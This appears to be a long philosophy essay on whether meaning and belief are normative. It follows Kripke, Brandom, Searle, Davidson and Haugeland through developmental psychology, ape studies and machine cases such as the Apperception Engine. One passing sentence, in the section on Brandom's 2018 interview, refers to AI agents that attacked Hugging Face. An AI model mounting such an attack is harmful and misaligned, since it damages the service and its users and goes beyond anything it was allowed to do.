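Claudine Verheggen suggests a comparison with chess, where you must move your king and a rook in a certain way if you want to castle. This "must" depends on what you want, but it differs from the advice to take a coat, because moving the pieces that way is what castling *is*. Perhaps anyone who wants to say something with the word "copper" is similarly bound by its meaning. But a false statement is still a statement, whereas an illegal move isn't castling. If Ruth only wants to say something meaningful, she can say "The coin is copper" even when the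 coin is steel.

So the argument from correctness does not succeed as it stands, but its failure does not refute Brandom's claim that norms give words their meaning. The argument starts with a word that already has a meaning and tries to derive an "ought" from it, so even if it succeeded, it might not support his claim. His own case depends mainly on showing that neither explicit rules nor regularities can distinguish correct uses from mistakes.

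Wikforss agrees that a theory must leave room for mistakes but denies that it needs norms to do so. She traces the problem to the assumption that any difference in how people use a word is a difference in what they mean by it. Someone who explains meaning by use can instead claim only that people who mean different things by a word must also differ somewhere in how they use it. Wikforss also suggests that dispositions can fail to show themselves. A fragile glass may survive a fall if something interferes, and Ruth may be disposed to apply "copper" to copper yet apply it to brass on a bad day.

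But the sceptic can attack whatever principle is supposed to get us from Ruth's dispositions to what she means. Her dispositions amount to meaning plus on one principle and meaning quus on another, and they don't determine which principle we should use. Anti-normativism therefore removes only one of Kripke's two requirements. A theory no longer has to explain why Ruth *ought* to say 125, but it still has to explain why "plus" stands for addition. Normativists face the same problem, because they have to explain why she is subject to the norm for plus rather than the norm for quus.

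### Whether belief aims at truth

Boghossian later gave up the thesis about language. In a passage from 2005 that Peregrin quotes, he wrote that it "has no plausibility whatever", because assertion does not aim at the truth in the way that belief does. He still thought mental content was normative, and argued for this from the nature of belief.

The idea that belief aims at truth helps to distinguish belief from other attitudes. Ruth makes no mistake if she imagines that a steel coin is copper, or supposes it for the sake of argument, but she does if she believes it. People also seem to recognise this aim when they decide what to believe. To decide whether to believe that the coin is copper, Ruth has to consider whether it *is* copper, and an offer of money for believing it would not help her decide.

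Ruth can see a mug on her desk and believe that it is there without trying to achieve anything, so the "aim" of belief cannot simply be a goal that the believer has. Millikan would explain the aim by biological function. Normativists say instead that truth is a standard believers are answerable to, so Ruth ought to believe that the mug is there only if it is.

One objection is that nobody can use this norm as a guide. To apply it to her belief that the coin is copper, Ruth must first decide whether the coin is copper, and by then she has already made up her mind. A rule to follow the evidence would help her more, and some normativists think that people aim at truth by following such rules. Other critics say that true beliefs are valuable because they help us get what we want, or for moral reasons, and that neither makes it part of the nature of belief that we ought to have true ones.

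To extend the argument from belief to content, Boghossian adds that we cannot understand content without understanding its role in belief. This is the weakest point of the argument. Children seem to acquire the concept of desire before that of belief, and desires have contents too. Even if Boghossian is right about how we understand content, norms that apply to belief might not apply to content.

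When Ruth supposes that a coin is copper and then comes to believe it, the content stays the same, but only the belief is wrong if the coin is steel. This is a reason to think that the norm belongs to the attitude and not to the content. Brandom could reply that only someone who can make judgments can suppose anything, and that the content of a supposition depends on what she would be committed to if she judged it true. But that is a substantial theory of supposition, and it does not follow from the claim that belief aims at truth.

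Norms of meaning and norms of belief are separate. David Lewis explained linguistic conventions as regularities that persist because each person has a reason to conform if others do. Someone who accepts this account could say that "copper" has its meaning without any norms, and still hold that Ruth ought not to believe that the coin is copper without evidence. Someone else could compare words to chess pieces, which depend on rules, and think of belief as a state with a certain causal role. On this view, a false belief would be inaccurate and often inconvenient, but it would not violate any norm.

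### What follows for machines

Some authors use Kripke's argument to deny that machines mean anything by their output. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can produce the pattern of addition without following the rule, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate and correct one's actions. In *If God Looked Into AIs*, Sambrotta (2023) grants that computers have dispositions to draw inferences, but holds that meaning depends on norms we bind ourselves to.

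If anti-normativism is right, these arguments fail, because the absence of norms would not show that a language model's states lack content. Whether those states are about copper would depend on the kinds of fact that representational and functional theories describe, such as what causes the states, their history and what they do.

Even if anti-normativism about content were true, it would not follow that the model's states have content. Something would still have to make them about copper and not just the word "copper", or about addition and not quaddition. Nor would it follow that the model believes anything, since a state could represent the coin as copper without being a belief. Asserting something might also still require taking responsibility for it, in which case a model could produce true, meaningful sentences without ever asserting one.

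Normativism would not rule out machines either. Kripke's sceptic finds no fact about Ruth on her own that determines what she means, so his argument can't show that a person has something a machine lacks. Much depends on what it takes for a norm to apply to someone. If the norms for "copper" apply the way laws do, even to people who have never heard of them, they could apply to a model's sentences whether or not the model accepts them, though they might then also apply to the sorting machine's labels. On a stricter view, norms apply only to speakers who follow or at least accept them.

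Sambrotta takes the stricter view and uses the regress of rules to argue that nothing inside a computer could amount to following a rule. If a stored instruction needed another instruction to interpret it, the computer would never get started. In fact, its circuits carry out the instruction without needing another. This avoids the regress but leaves Brandom's other problem. Many patterns fit the circuits' behaviour, and we still have to say which one the circuits ought to follow. A description of the neurons in Ruth's brain would leave the same problem.

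Hannah Ginsborg proposes a condition between following a rule and merely having a disposition. She thinks a speaker must be disposed to use a word in a certain way and must also take those uses to be appropriate, but need not have a rule in mind. The parrot has the disposition but presumably does not take its uses to be appropriate. Alexander Miller objects that we cannot make sense of taking a use to be appropriate unless the speaker already takes the word to have a meaning or a standard. If Ginsborg can answer him, it would matter whether a model has this attitude to its own words, and we could not find that out from a record of right answers.

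*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that started without language and developed shared signals through trial and reward. It concludes that whether the agents follow a rule or merely act in accordance with one depends on one's philosophical commitments, since the structural facts are the same either way. Ginsborg and Brandom would ask, more specifically, whether the agents ever treated a signal as a mistake.

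## Whether commitment can come before thought

To treat a signal as a mistake, one apparently has to think that it is a mistake. When Ruth calls a steel coin copper and Anil takes her to be wrong, he seems to have a thought about her claim, and that thought has a content of its own. This causes trouble for Brandom, who explains content by what people take one another to be committed to. Critics say that he argues in a circle:

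1. Ruth's claim has its content because of the commitments and entitlements that go with it.
2. Commitments and entitlements exist only because people take one another to have them.
3. Taking someone to be committed to something is a thought with content.
4. So Brandom explains content by means of thoughts that already have it.

Brandom accepts the first two statements, so he has to show that the third is false.

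### Searle's order of explanation

Searle thinks that thought comes before language, and language before social institutions. On his view, Ruth's beliefs and intentions have their content because of how her brain works. She gives content to the sounds she makes by intending them to be true only if the coin is copper. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle says that social institutions depend on people collectively accepting that "X counts as Y in context C". A carved piece of wood counts as a queen in chess, and a printed piece of paper counts as ten pounds, because people think of them that way. People create commitments in the same way, so commitments can't explain how anyone came to have thoughts.

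This order makes it easy to see how an infant or a castaway could think. It is clearly right about some norms, since nobody could owe ten pounds unless people had thoughts about money, but it doesn't follow that every norm depends on such thoughts. Searle calls the mind's intentionality intrinsic and regards it as a biological product of the brain, as natural as digestion. He and others have used the notion of intrinsic intentionality to argue that computers running programs have none. But he says little about what makes a brain state about copper. Someone who wants to start with the mind could fill this gap with Millikan's or Dretske's theory.

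### Punishing people who enter a hut

Brandom replies in *Making It Explicit* that people can treat something as wrong by what they do. He imagines a community without language in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a certain tree. The others beat anyone who enters without one. A villager can punish people in this way without the concept of a leaf or of permission. If so, the villagers treat entering without a leaf as wrong before any of them can think that it is wrong.

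But a cow that touches an electric fence also gets hurt and learns to keep away, and the fence doesn't treat the cow as having done wrong. The villagers can also make mistakes. Suppose they beat a man who had a leaf but held it where they could not see it. If "wrong" just meant "followed by a beating", he would have done wrong. Brandom concludes that what matters is whether the villagers *ought* to beat someone, so we cannot tell what the rule is from the beatings alone. Kripke's sceptic would add that any number of past beatings fits many different rules.

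Brandom then considers villagers who punish an offender by barring him from their weekly festival instead of beating him. His punishment is that it is now wrong for him to attend, and if he turns up anyway, they might bar him from something else. We can't say what this punishment consists in without using words such as "wrong" and "may". Some of a community's norms may rest on physical punishment, but many will rest on other norms.

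Brandom therefore concedes that he cannot reduce norms to facts about what people do or are disposed to do. He explains content by norms but doesn't explain norms in other terms. He points out that starting from norms doesn't rule out explaining them later in non-normative terms, but his own argument against reducing norms to regularities is a reason to doubt that anyone will succeed.

Joseph Heath, in *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, calls the chapter of *Making It Explicit* that defends this starting point one of the most unsatisfactory in the book. Brandom introduced implicit norms to avoid an endless regress of rules without turning correctness into mere regular behaviour, and Hattiangadi argues that they fail to do this. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, answers that they can do both if we understand sanctions properly. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping,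 and Normative Phenomenalism*, also thinks one can read Brandom as neither reducing norms nor arguing in a circle, though on this reading Brandom has misdescribed his own project.

The hut example weakens the circularity objection. The villagers' attitudes are directed at something, since they keep a particular man away from a particular festival because of what he did. But this could be practical intentionality, like that of a cat stalking a bird. Brandom wants to explain discursive intentionality, and he can do that without circularity if the attitudes he starts with are only practical. In that case, some intentionality comes before commitment, as Searle says, and Brandom needs someone else's theory, perhaps Millikan's, to explain it.

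### From punishment to reasons

The villagers also have nothing like a claim yet. They distinguish permitted acts from forbidden ones, but they cannot ask each other for reasons or give them. In the interview *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle*, Frápolli and Wischin (2019) asked Brandom about animals that seem to have norms. He answered that creatures must do more than treat some acts as appropriate and others as inappropriate. They must also track commitments separately from entitlements, and treat both as passing between claims by inference and between speakers by testimony.

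The villagers might get closer to this in the following way. Suppose a villager standing near the tree can make a certain cry, and the people at the hut then let his friend in without checking for a leaf. If the friend has no leaf, they punish the villager who cried out and ignore his cries for a month. The cry now gives other people a right to do something, and the villager has to answer for it. Suppose also that someone else can make a different cry that suspends the first until the two of them have gone to look. The villagers would then treat the first villager as still bound by his cry but no longer entitled to have others rely on it.

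The practice in this story can start without anyone thinking that something is so. Still, the cry has only one use, so it might as well mean "let him in" as "he has a leaf". To mean "he has a leaf", it would have to matter in other situations too, such as when someone needs a leaf to wrap food or wants to know whether the tree is bare. Sanctions can add up to discursive norms only if there are a great many of them, connected in the right way. Brandom describes the connections in detail, but he doesn't show that creatures without concepts could build up the whole system.

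### Whether a whole community could be wrong

The rule about the hut is whatever the villagers have made it. If for years they all accepted leaves from a different tree, it would be odd to say they were all mistaken. Claims about copper are different, because everyone can be wrong about whether a hill contains any. According to Kiryushchenko (2016), there is general agreement that Brandom has not fully explained the difference between what is correct and what everyone in a community takes to be correct. Wu (2022) discusses the same problem in *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms*.

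John McDowell raised this problem in 1984 for theories on which a community's agreement makes a use of a word correct. He thought such theories lose the idea that things are a certain way whatever we say about them. In 1997 Gideon Rosen asked whose attitudes are supposed to make the rules in Brandom's theory. If people's actual attitudes make them, it seems people can't all be wrong. If only their proper attitudes count, something else must make those attitudes proper.

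Brandom chooses proper attitudes, which fits his refusal to reduce norms to anything else. He also rejects theories based on communal agreement. He argues that only the members of a community assess anything, not the community itself, and that any member can assess wrongly. McDowell would also refuse to reduce norms, but he doubts that we need a construction like Brandom's. He thinks we should not expect to explain meaning from outside a practice in which people already understand one another.

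Jürgen Habermas suspected that Brandom gets objectivity by assuming a world already made up of facts that fit our concepts, rather than from social practice. People would then only have to take these facts in. Steinberger (2022), in *Habermas, Brandom and the Politics of Pragmatism*, explains that Habermas preferred to appeal to failure. When a plan fails, we can know that something has resisted us, even if we can't say what the world is like apart from how we think about it.

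Brandom answers in *Facts norms and normative facts* that on his view, too, finding things out takes experiments. He also thinks there were facts before anyone used concepts, including the fact that nobody was using any. But he explains how claims can be objective by saying that people give things authority over what they say, not by appealing to facts. Suppose Ruth and Anil bet on whether a coin is copper and agree to settle it by measuring the coin's density. They chose how to settle the bet, but they can't choose the result. Brandom thinks claims in general answer to the world in this way, and that once we understand what people are doing when they give things this authority, saying that there are facts adds little.

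This explains how something other than a person can have authority over a claim, but not how the claim came to be about copper rather than anything that passes the tests people happen to use for copper. Steinberger finds Brandom's self-defence unconvincing. He also thinks it was unnecessary, because Brandom's view is better than Habermas's and differs from it more than Brandom admits.

Habermas also objected that Brandom's scorekeeper resembles an observer more than the person a speaker addresses, who owes the speaker an answer. Brandom largely accepted this objection, but pointed out that speakers in his account do challenge one another.

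### Recognition and history

Brandom's later work uses Hegel's idea of mutual recognition to explain further how people can make norms that bind them. His example is someone who wants to be a good chess player. She can't become one just by thinking that she is, but she can decide which players to count as good, and she succeeds if they count her as good too. If she sets her standard low, recognition from a few beginners is enough.

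Claims work similarly. Ruth chooses whether to call the coin copper, but by using the word she recognises other people, including metallurgists, as able to hold her to what it means. They can tell her that she is committed to the coin's melting at about 1,085 degrees Celsius, even if she has never thought about melting points. But mutual recognition is not enough for objectivity, since people who recognise one another can all be wrong.

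Brandom therefore adds a historical element. In one of his examples, someone calls a liquid an acid if it tastes sour and expects acids to turn litmus paper red. Then a sour liquid turns the paper blue. She now has incompatible commitments and has to change something, perhaps by deciding that only some sour liquids are acids. Looking back, she can say that "acid" required this all along and that the blue paper helped her discover it.

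He compares this to common law, in which a judge decides a new case by selecting the earlier decisions she regards as good precedents, presenting them as gradually revealing a principle, and applying that principle. In a sense she makes law, because nobody had stated the principle before. But she also has to find it in the earlier decisions, and later judges will determine whether she succeeded. In *Genealogy and Magnanimity*, Brandom contrasts a mean-spirited critic, who explains each decision by the judge's circumstances, such as her politics or her breakfast, with a generous one, who treats the norm as real and as having guided what the judge did.

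Brandom's account allows later people to say that everyone before them was wrong, and to expect that others will say the same about them. But two judges can tell different stories about the same cases, and each can make her own decision look like progress. Brandom can say that a third judge may later correct them both, but the third may be corrected in turn. Some stories about acids are better than others partly because litmus paper turns blue whether or not anyone expects it to. So Brandom's account of objectivity depends on people's practical contact with things as much as on their recognition of one another.

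### Davidson on thought and talk

Davidson argued on different grounds that thought cannot come before language. In *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982), he reasoned roughly as follows. A creature can have beliefs only if it can be surprised. Suppose I believe I have a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and find none. I am surprised because I realise that my belief was false. So I must have the idea that a belief can be true or false, which means that I have the concept of belief. Davidson thought we get this concept by interpreting what other people say, because that is where we need to distinguish what someone holds true from what is true. A creature without language would not have the concept, and therefore would have no beliefs.

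Davidson discusses a dog that chases a cat toward an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asks whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, and finds nothing in the dog's behaviour that settles the question. He thinks that we can attribute a particular belief to the dog only if it has many others, such as the beliefs that trees need soil and have leaves.

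The weakest step is the one from surprise to the concept of belief. A dog that finds its usually full food bowl empty may search around it. We can describe this as a response to a failed expectation without supposing that the dog thinks about its own expectations. Davidson also admitted that he could not prove that language is the only way to get the idea of objective truth. Young children are another problem for his argument. In a standard test, a child watches one person put a toy somewhere and leave, and then another person moves the toy. When asked where the first person will look for it, most children under four point to where it really is. If this shows that three-year-olds lack the concept of false belief, then Davidson's argument implies that they have no beliefs at all. But the result may show only that they find the question hard.

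Brandom agrees that conceptual thought needs language and other people, but his argument does not require thinkers to have the concept of belief. A three-year-old can claim that something is a dog, and withdraw the claim when someone corrects her, without any theory of what goes on in people's minds.

### Children who correct a puppet

Psychologists have tested when children begin to hold others to norms. The best-known experiments are in *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello 2008). In the first study, 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds (average ages 36 and 26 months) watched an adult move a block across a board into a gutter in two ways, by pushing it with a bat and by tilting the board. In one condition she called using the bat "daxing" and treated tilting the board as a mistake. In the other she presented the two actions as equally good. A puppet called Max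 then arrived, announced either that he would dax or that he would show the child something, and tilted the board.

The three-year-olds told Max things like "It does not go like this!" significantly more often when he had made a mistake than when he had done the same thing outside the game. The two-year-olds showed that difference only when the researchers also counted commands such as "Take the stick!"

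In a second study every child learned the game, and only Max's announcement varied. He said either that he would dax too or that he would build something instead, and then he always built. Again, children protested more when he had said he would play. Setting aside differences between individual children, his announcement accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in protest among 24 three-year-olds and 23 per cent among 24 two-year-olds, who played simpler versions of the games and hardly ever used words for norms.

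Related work makes it harder to say that children only repeat rules they have heard. Rakoczy (2008) found similar protests in pretend games where nobody had stated any rules. In one, the players had agreed to treat an object as soap, and the puppet pretended to eat it. In *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009), the puppet did the same thing in two places, only one of which was for the game, and three-year-olds were sensitive to the difference. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) conclude that children as young as two or three understand such rules as applying to anyone who plays. Paulus and Schmidt point out in *The early development of the normative mind* that children enforce rules even when a violation does not affect them.

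However, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, argue that protest alone is not enough to show that a child understands norms. The children might object because Max disobeyed the adult, because they want to help him when he seems unable to play, or just because they notice that he said one thing and did another. They also worry more broadly that children may protest at what is merely silly, and cite a 2012 experiment in which children aged three to five objected more to a puppet that tried to polish jewels with a marker pen than to one that broke a convention.

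These explanations don't fit every experiment equally well. Max made no misleading announcement in the study with two places. Brandl and colleagues themselves say that none of their three explanations applies to a 2011 study in which children protested when property rights were violated. They also describe work by Marco Schmidt and others that comes closer to what Brandom requires. In one experiment, three-year-olds enforced moral rules on everyone but enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group. In another, a puppet wrongly objected to what someone was doing, and three-year-olds defended that person with remarks such as "Yes, you may play with it."

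A child who says this treats a criticism as open to criticism, which the villagers at the hut did not do. But she is defending someone's right to act, not someone's right to make a claim. All these children could talk, so the experiments can't show whether norms or thought comes first. Searle and Brandom can both accept the results, and Rakoczy and colleagues describe their games using Searle's formula. Evidence from infants would be more useful. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that games with fixed rules tell us little about social norms, and that a sense of norms begins in the first year of life as a practical skill in dealing with other people. If that is right, it supports the idea behind Brandom's hut, though it doesn't show that infants have no thoughts while learning the skill.

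### Great apes and the bright line

Brandom told Frápolli and Wischin that he sees "a sharp, bright line" between creatures that can make claims and those that can't. He thinks a creature can have norms without being able to make claims. He had talked at length with the psychologist Michael Tomasello, a co-author of the daxing experiments, and thinks Tomasello has shown that some primates' dealings with one another are normative. But he sees no evidence that apes keep separate track of commitments and entitlements, and he reports that Tomasello agreed.

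The evidence on apes is mixed. Katrin Riedl, Tomasello and colleagues found in 2012 that chimpanzees retaliated against a thief who took their own food but did not punish one who took another chimpanzee's. The children who corrected Max behaved differently, although stealing food and misplaying a game are very different offences. But chimpanzees do seem to respond to the quality of evidence. In experiments that Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues published in 2025, chimpanzees received one clue about where food was and then another that pointed somewhere else. They tended to change their choice if the new clue was stronger and keep it if the new clue was weaker. This is hard to reconcile with Davidson's claim that creatures without language have no beliefs. Brandom can accept it more easily, because a chimpanzee can weigh clues without any other chimpanzee holding it to its first choice or relying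 on its word.

Frápolli suggested that whether the line is sharp depends on how much of the system a creature must have in order to have any of it. If a few connected inferences are enough for a simple concept, creatures could approach full understanding by degrees. Brandom acknowledged a tension between his pragmatism, which generally leads him to look for intermediate cases, and his rationalism, which depends on sharp distinctions. On this question he sides with his rationalism. He said the line is sharp because a set of practices either has the right structure or does not.

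The experiments suggest that children acquire the parts of this structure at different times. Two-year-olds mostly give commands where three-year-olds cite norms, and three-year-olds can already defend what someone else may do. None of this shows that children this young distinguish being committed to a claim from being entitled to it. Brandom can accept that development is gradual and still define discursive practice exactly, much as the rules of chess are exact although children learn them piece by piece. But then it may be indeterminate for months or years whether a particular child is making claims, and most adults begin asking her for reasons long before that period is over.

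## Whether a machine could undertake a commitment

Brandom distinguishes creatures that make claims from those that don't by what they do, so his distinction doesn't exclude machines from the start. Philosophers who connect thought with commitment disagree about whether a machine could make claims. Brandom thinks one might, and Richard Evans has built a program to Kant's specifications. Others think a machine lacks something that commitment requires, such as caring about the truth.

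### Building talk out of simpler abilities

A familiar argument for artificial intelligence is that thinking is manipulating symbols according to rules, which computers can do. In his lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, Brandom (2007; published 2008 in *Between Saying and Doing*) thinks this puts the emphasis in the wrong place. Computers also manipulate symbols to simulate forest fires, and nobody confuses the simulation with a fire. Anyone who says that simulated thought is real thought has to show that thinking differs from fire in this respect.

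Brandom asks instead whether an algorithm could assemble the ability to talk from simpler abilities. His model is long division. A pupil who can multiply and subtract needs only a recipe for when to do which, and she can learn both without knowing how to divide. Wiggling a finger is different, because people don't do it by doing something else. What Brandom calls *pragmatic AI* is the claim that some set of abilities meets two conditions:

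1. An algorithm can combine them into the ability to take part in a discursive practice, in which people make claims.
2. Something that takes part in no such practice could have each of them.

Without the second condition the claim would be trivial, since the ability to talk can always be "assembled" from itself.

Brandom accepts the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who talk with it cannot tell it from a human. If nobody could ever tell the difference, however long and wide-ranging the conversation, he sees no point in denying that the machine was really talking. He doubts whether an algorithm could enable a machine to pass such a test.

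### Fridgeons

Brandom admits that he has no conclusive argument against pragmatic AI. His best candidate for an ability that no algorithm could assemble from simpler ones is adjusting one's other beliefs after learning something new. Which facts matter to Ruth, the chemist, depends on what else she believes. She has to see that varnish on a coin matters to whether the bulb will light and that the day of the week does not.

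The difficulty is how many facts there are to ignore. Fodor defined a particle as a *fridgeon* if his fridge is on. Whenever the fridge starts up, Ruth's coin becomes a coin made of fridgeons. Similarly, a death in Provo, Utah, may give Ruth the new property of having the same eye colour as the town's oldest resident. Brandom argues as follows:

1. Anyone who can talk can describe endlessly many properties like these, so a change in one thing changes some property of everything else.
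2. Almost all of these changes are irrelevant to any particular inference, but none is irrelevant to every inference.
3. A speaker must therefore be able to tell, for each inference, which changes to ignore.
4. Nobody can ignore what they could not have attended to, and a creature without language cannot attend to fridgeons.
5. So there is no reason to expect that an algorithm could build this ability out of the abilities of creatures without language.

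The second step explains why Ruth can't just list silly properties and disregard them. If Anil bets her that the coin will be made of fridgeons at noon, who wins depends on whether the fridge is on then.

The third step seems to require too much. A cat walks across the kitchen floor without worrying that the floor has turned into fridgeons, because it cannot have the thought. Ruth could have the thought, but she almost never does. She doesn't have to decide whether fridgeons matter until someone mentions them, and then the decision is usually easy. This would still be a skill that cats lack, but it is much less demanding than sorting endlessly many properties for every inference.

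### Training

The argument might seem to prove too much, since infants become speakers and so did our ancestors. Brandom answers that abilities can also come from training. In each basic step of training, the trainee responds to a stimulus, the trainer reacts, and the trainee's dispositions change. We can say in advance what it takes to carry out an algorithm, but not what enables a child to learn to catch a ball through practice. We can find out whether a course of training will work on a particular kind of trainee only by trying it.

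The scoring stage of a language model's training works in much this way, and nothing in the lecture implies that it cannot produce a speaker. But Brandom also takes from Wittgenstein the idea that pupils carry on as their teachers do partly because they are wired the same way, and a network is wired differently. The models whose accuracy collapsed on sums longer than those in their training may be an example of a trainee carrying on differently.

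A trained model also makes it harder to separate training from algorithms. Nobody could have specified its numbers in advance, but once trained, it produces answers by running an algorithm made up of simple operations, such as multiplying and adding, that a pocket calculator can do without being able to talk. If the model could really tell which new facts matter to an inference, its ability would seem to meet both of Brandom's conditions, and he would have been wrong to doubt pragmatic AI. He could reply that billions of numbers don't help us understand how talking is built up from simpler abilities, but his conditions don't require us to understand it.

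### Joining in and starting from scratch

Frápolli and Wischin asked Brandom about artificial intelligence in July 2018, before language models could hold much of a conversation. He answered that he saw no reason in principle why a computer could not make claims. He rejected Searle's view that a machine would need to be conscious first, and said that an on/off switch was no obstacle either.

Brandom separated two questions: whether a computer could join our practices and use words we have already given meanings, and whether a group of computers could, independently of us, give meanings to the messages they send each other. He thought the second much more challenging but did not rule it out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face bear only on the first question, because they wrote to one another largely in human language. Agents that start without language and develop their own signals are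 better evidence on the second, though sharing a signal requires much less than giving and asking for reasons.

Brandom called computers "second-class members of our discursive community" because we already rely on them as reporters, much as we rely on instruments. He thought the greatest technical obstacle to full membership was reasoning in which a new premise can spoil a good inference. In such reasoning, one has to set possible objections aside until someone raises them. He wasn't sure neural networks were suited to this, and said we don't understand our own ability well enough to tell.

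Language models have removed part of the obstacle. Earlier programs risked having to check every stored belief against every new fact. A language model has no list of stored beliefs to check, because training has already shaped how much each part of the text affects the next token. Current models can generally handle everyday cases such as the varnished coin, though this doesn't show that they are reliable. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the models of the time did much worse. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so that result is weak evidence about current ones.

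Even perfect performance on such problems would show only that a model draws the right conclusions. It would not show that the model undertakes commitments, because the problems don't test whether it defends or withdraws what it has said when someone objects. Testing that requires objecting to the model's earlier statements and seeing how it responds.

### A machine built to Kant's plan

Evans started from Kant's question of how a mind turns sensations into experience of a world. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, describe a program called the Apperception Engine, which receives a series of sensor readings and constructs a theory to explain them. The theory consists of objects, concepts, a starting state, rules for how things change, and constraints on what can be true together. It must reproduce the readings and also meet four conditions based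 on Kant's idea of unity:

- *Spatial unity*: a chain of relations connects all the objects.
- *Conceptual unity*: every concept appears in a constraint, such as "every sensor is either on or off, but not both".
- *Static unity*: whatever is true at one time satisfies all the constraints.
- *Temporal unity*: rules of cause and effect connect each state to the next.

One example has two sensors, A and B, and some readings are missing. The last three columns show what was happening according to one of the engine's theories.

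| Time | Reading of A | Reading of B | Theory: A | Theory: B | Theory: unseen object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missing | missing | on | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | on | on | off |
| 5 | missing | on | off | on | on |
| 6 | on | off | on | off | on |
| 7 | on | on | on | on | off |
| 8 | off | on | off | on | on |
| 9 | on | missing | on | off | on |
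| 10 | missing | missing | on | on | off |

Evans and colleagues compare three theories of these readings. One adds a third object that no sensor detects and arranges the three objects in a ring. One object is off at any time, and the off state passes from each object to the next. With this theory, the engine can fill in the missing readings at times 5 and 9, infer those at time 1 and predict those at time 10. The engine selects the theory with the fewest basic statements in its rules and starting state. The theory with the unseen object has 12, and the other two have 16 and 17.

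*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) tests the engine on five kinds of task: simple grid patterns that change by fixed rules, rhythms and nursery tunes, letter sequences from intelligence tests, combining information from different senses, and keeping track of objects that pass out of sight. The engine did better than the neural networks it was compared with, and reached human level on the letter sequences. Its performance dropped noticeably when any one of the unity conditions was switched off. However, the problems were tiny, with each sequence holding less than 300 bits, or about 37 typed characters. For the letter sequences, the engine was also told the order of the alphabet. According to the paper, the engine can already write much larger programs than comparable systems, and techniques from a system called Popper should let it tackle harder problems.

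A later version comes closer to what Kant described. In an experiment in Evans (2022), *The Apperception Engine*, the engine received 50 noisy readings, one at a time, from two light sensors and had to work out which were simultaneous. There were 2⁴⁹ ways to group them. The engine sorted the shades of grey into two kinds, again introduced an unseen object, and assigned it particular shades that no sensor had recorded.

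### Making one's own rules

Evans thinks this helps explain Kant's idea that a thinker is bound by rules of her own making. A Kantian agent may construct any rules it likes, provided they meet the unity conditions, and then runs the program it has written. Evans argues that those conditions are the minimum needed for a single self to be doing the constructing. He adds that an agent that stopped revising its rules would be "merely a machine". Compston (2024), reviewing Kim and Schönecker's collection, takes Evans to claim that Kant's philosophy could be the design for an artificial intelligence that is a person like us in at least some essential respects.

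Evans also uses Kant's self-legislating agent to explain what it would take for a machine's activity to count as thinking *that* something is so. He uses Brandom's interpretation of Hegel to explain how the machine could think *of* a particular thing and defer to the world about it. The main idea he takes from it is looking back over earlier uses of a concept, which Brandom also discusses in the lecture *Recollection and Recognition*. A machine that reprogrammed itself would likewise have to treat its old rules as partly successful attempts to get something right.

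The engine as built probably has not committed itself to anything. Its search cannot return a theory that breaks the unity conditions, because the program rejects every such theory. Ruth can hold incompatible beliefs for weeks, and on Brandom's reading she is responsible for sorting them out because she can fail to. In this respect the engine is closer to the planets, which cannot depart from the laws of mechanics, than to Ruth.

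Unity is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Evans and colleagues prove that every series of readings has a theory that meets all four conditions. One can invent a new property for each object at each moment and add a rule that each property follows the last, but such a theory explains nothing. The engine usually avoids these theories only because it prefers shorter ones, so much of what Kant attributed to unity comes from this preference.

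A machine could reduce both problems if it kept its old theories, found conflicts between them and had to repair them. It would still be working alone. Kant might accept that, since he thought each individual makes a unified self alone. For Hegel and Brandom, looking back over old theories is only half of what is needed. If the machine both made the rules and judged whether it had followed them, nobody else could hold it to what its concepts meant, although new sensor readings could still contradict its predictions.

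### Commitments that engineers define

Other researchers have defined commitment for machines more directly. In 1970 the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed rules for dialogues in which each participant has a *commitment store*, a public list of statements that changes as people assert, question and withdraw things. The list need not match what anyone believes. From the late 1990s the computer scientist Munindar Singh and others used commitments to describe how programs deal with one another. Their usual notation is

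C(*debtor*, *creditor*, *p*, *q*),

which means that the debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about *q* if *p* becomes true. For example, a seller's program may be committed to a buyer's program to have copper wire delivered if the buyer pays. Payment makes the commitment unconditional, and delivery discharges it. The programs can also cancel a commitment or pass it on.

An advantage of these definitions is that anyone can check whether a program has kept its commitments without examining its internal states. They also resemble Brandom's scorekeeping, though Singh defines commitments as promises to act and doesn't track entitlement to claims.

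But the engineer has stipulated that the program counts as the debtor. If the wire never arrives, the buyer will complain to the company that sold it. Like the camera system that helps detect offside in football, a program that records commitments keeps track of a status that it could never have itself.

### Machines that don't care

John Haugeland, for many years Brandom's colleague in Pittsburgh, wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He later developed this into a view of what it takes to think about objects at all. Suppose Ruth's measurements indicate that a coin is pure copper, but a magnet picks it up. Ruth refuses to accept both results. She repeats the measurements and checks the magnet, and if the conflict persists, she may eventually have to question what she was taught about copper. Haugeland thought that only because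 she insists on getting it right can she think about the coin rather than just produce approved sentences.

For Brandom, a commitment is a status that other people can attribute to Ruth, but for Haugeland it is more like devotion or resolve, and nobody else can have it for her. Haugeland thought that people might make one another follow shared rules without any of them caring about the truth, in which case their claims would not be answerable to the world.

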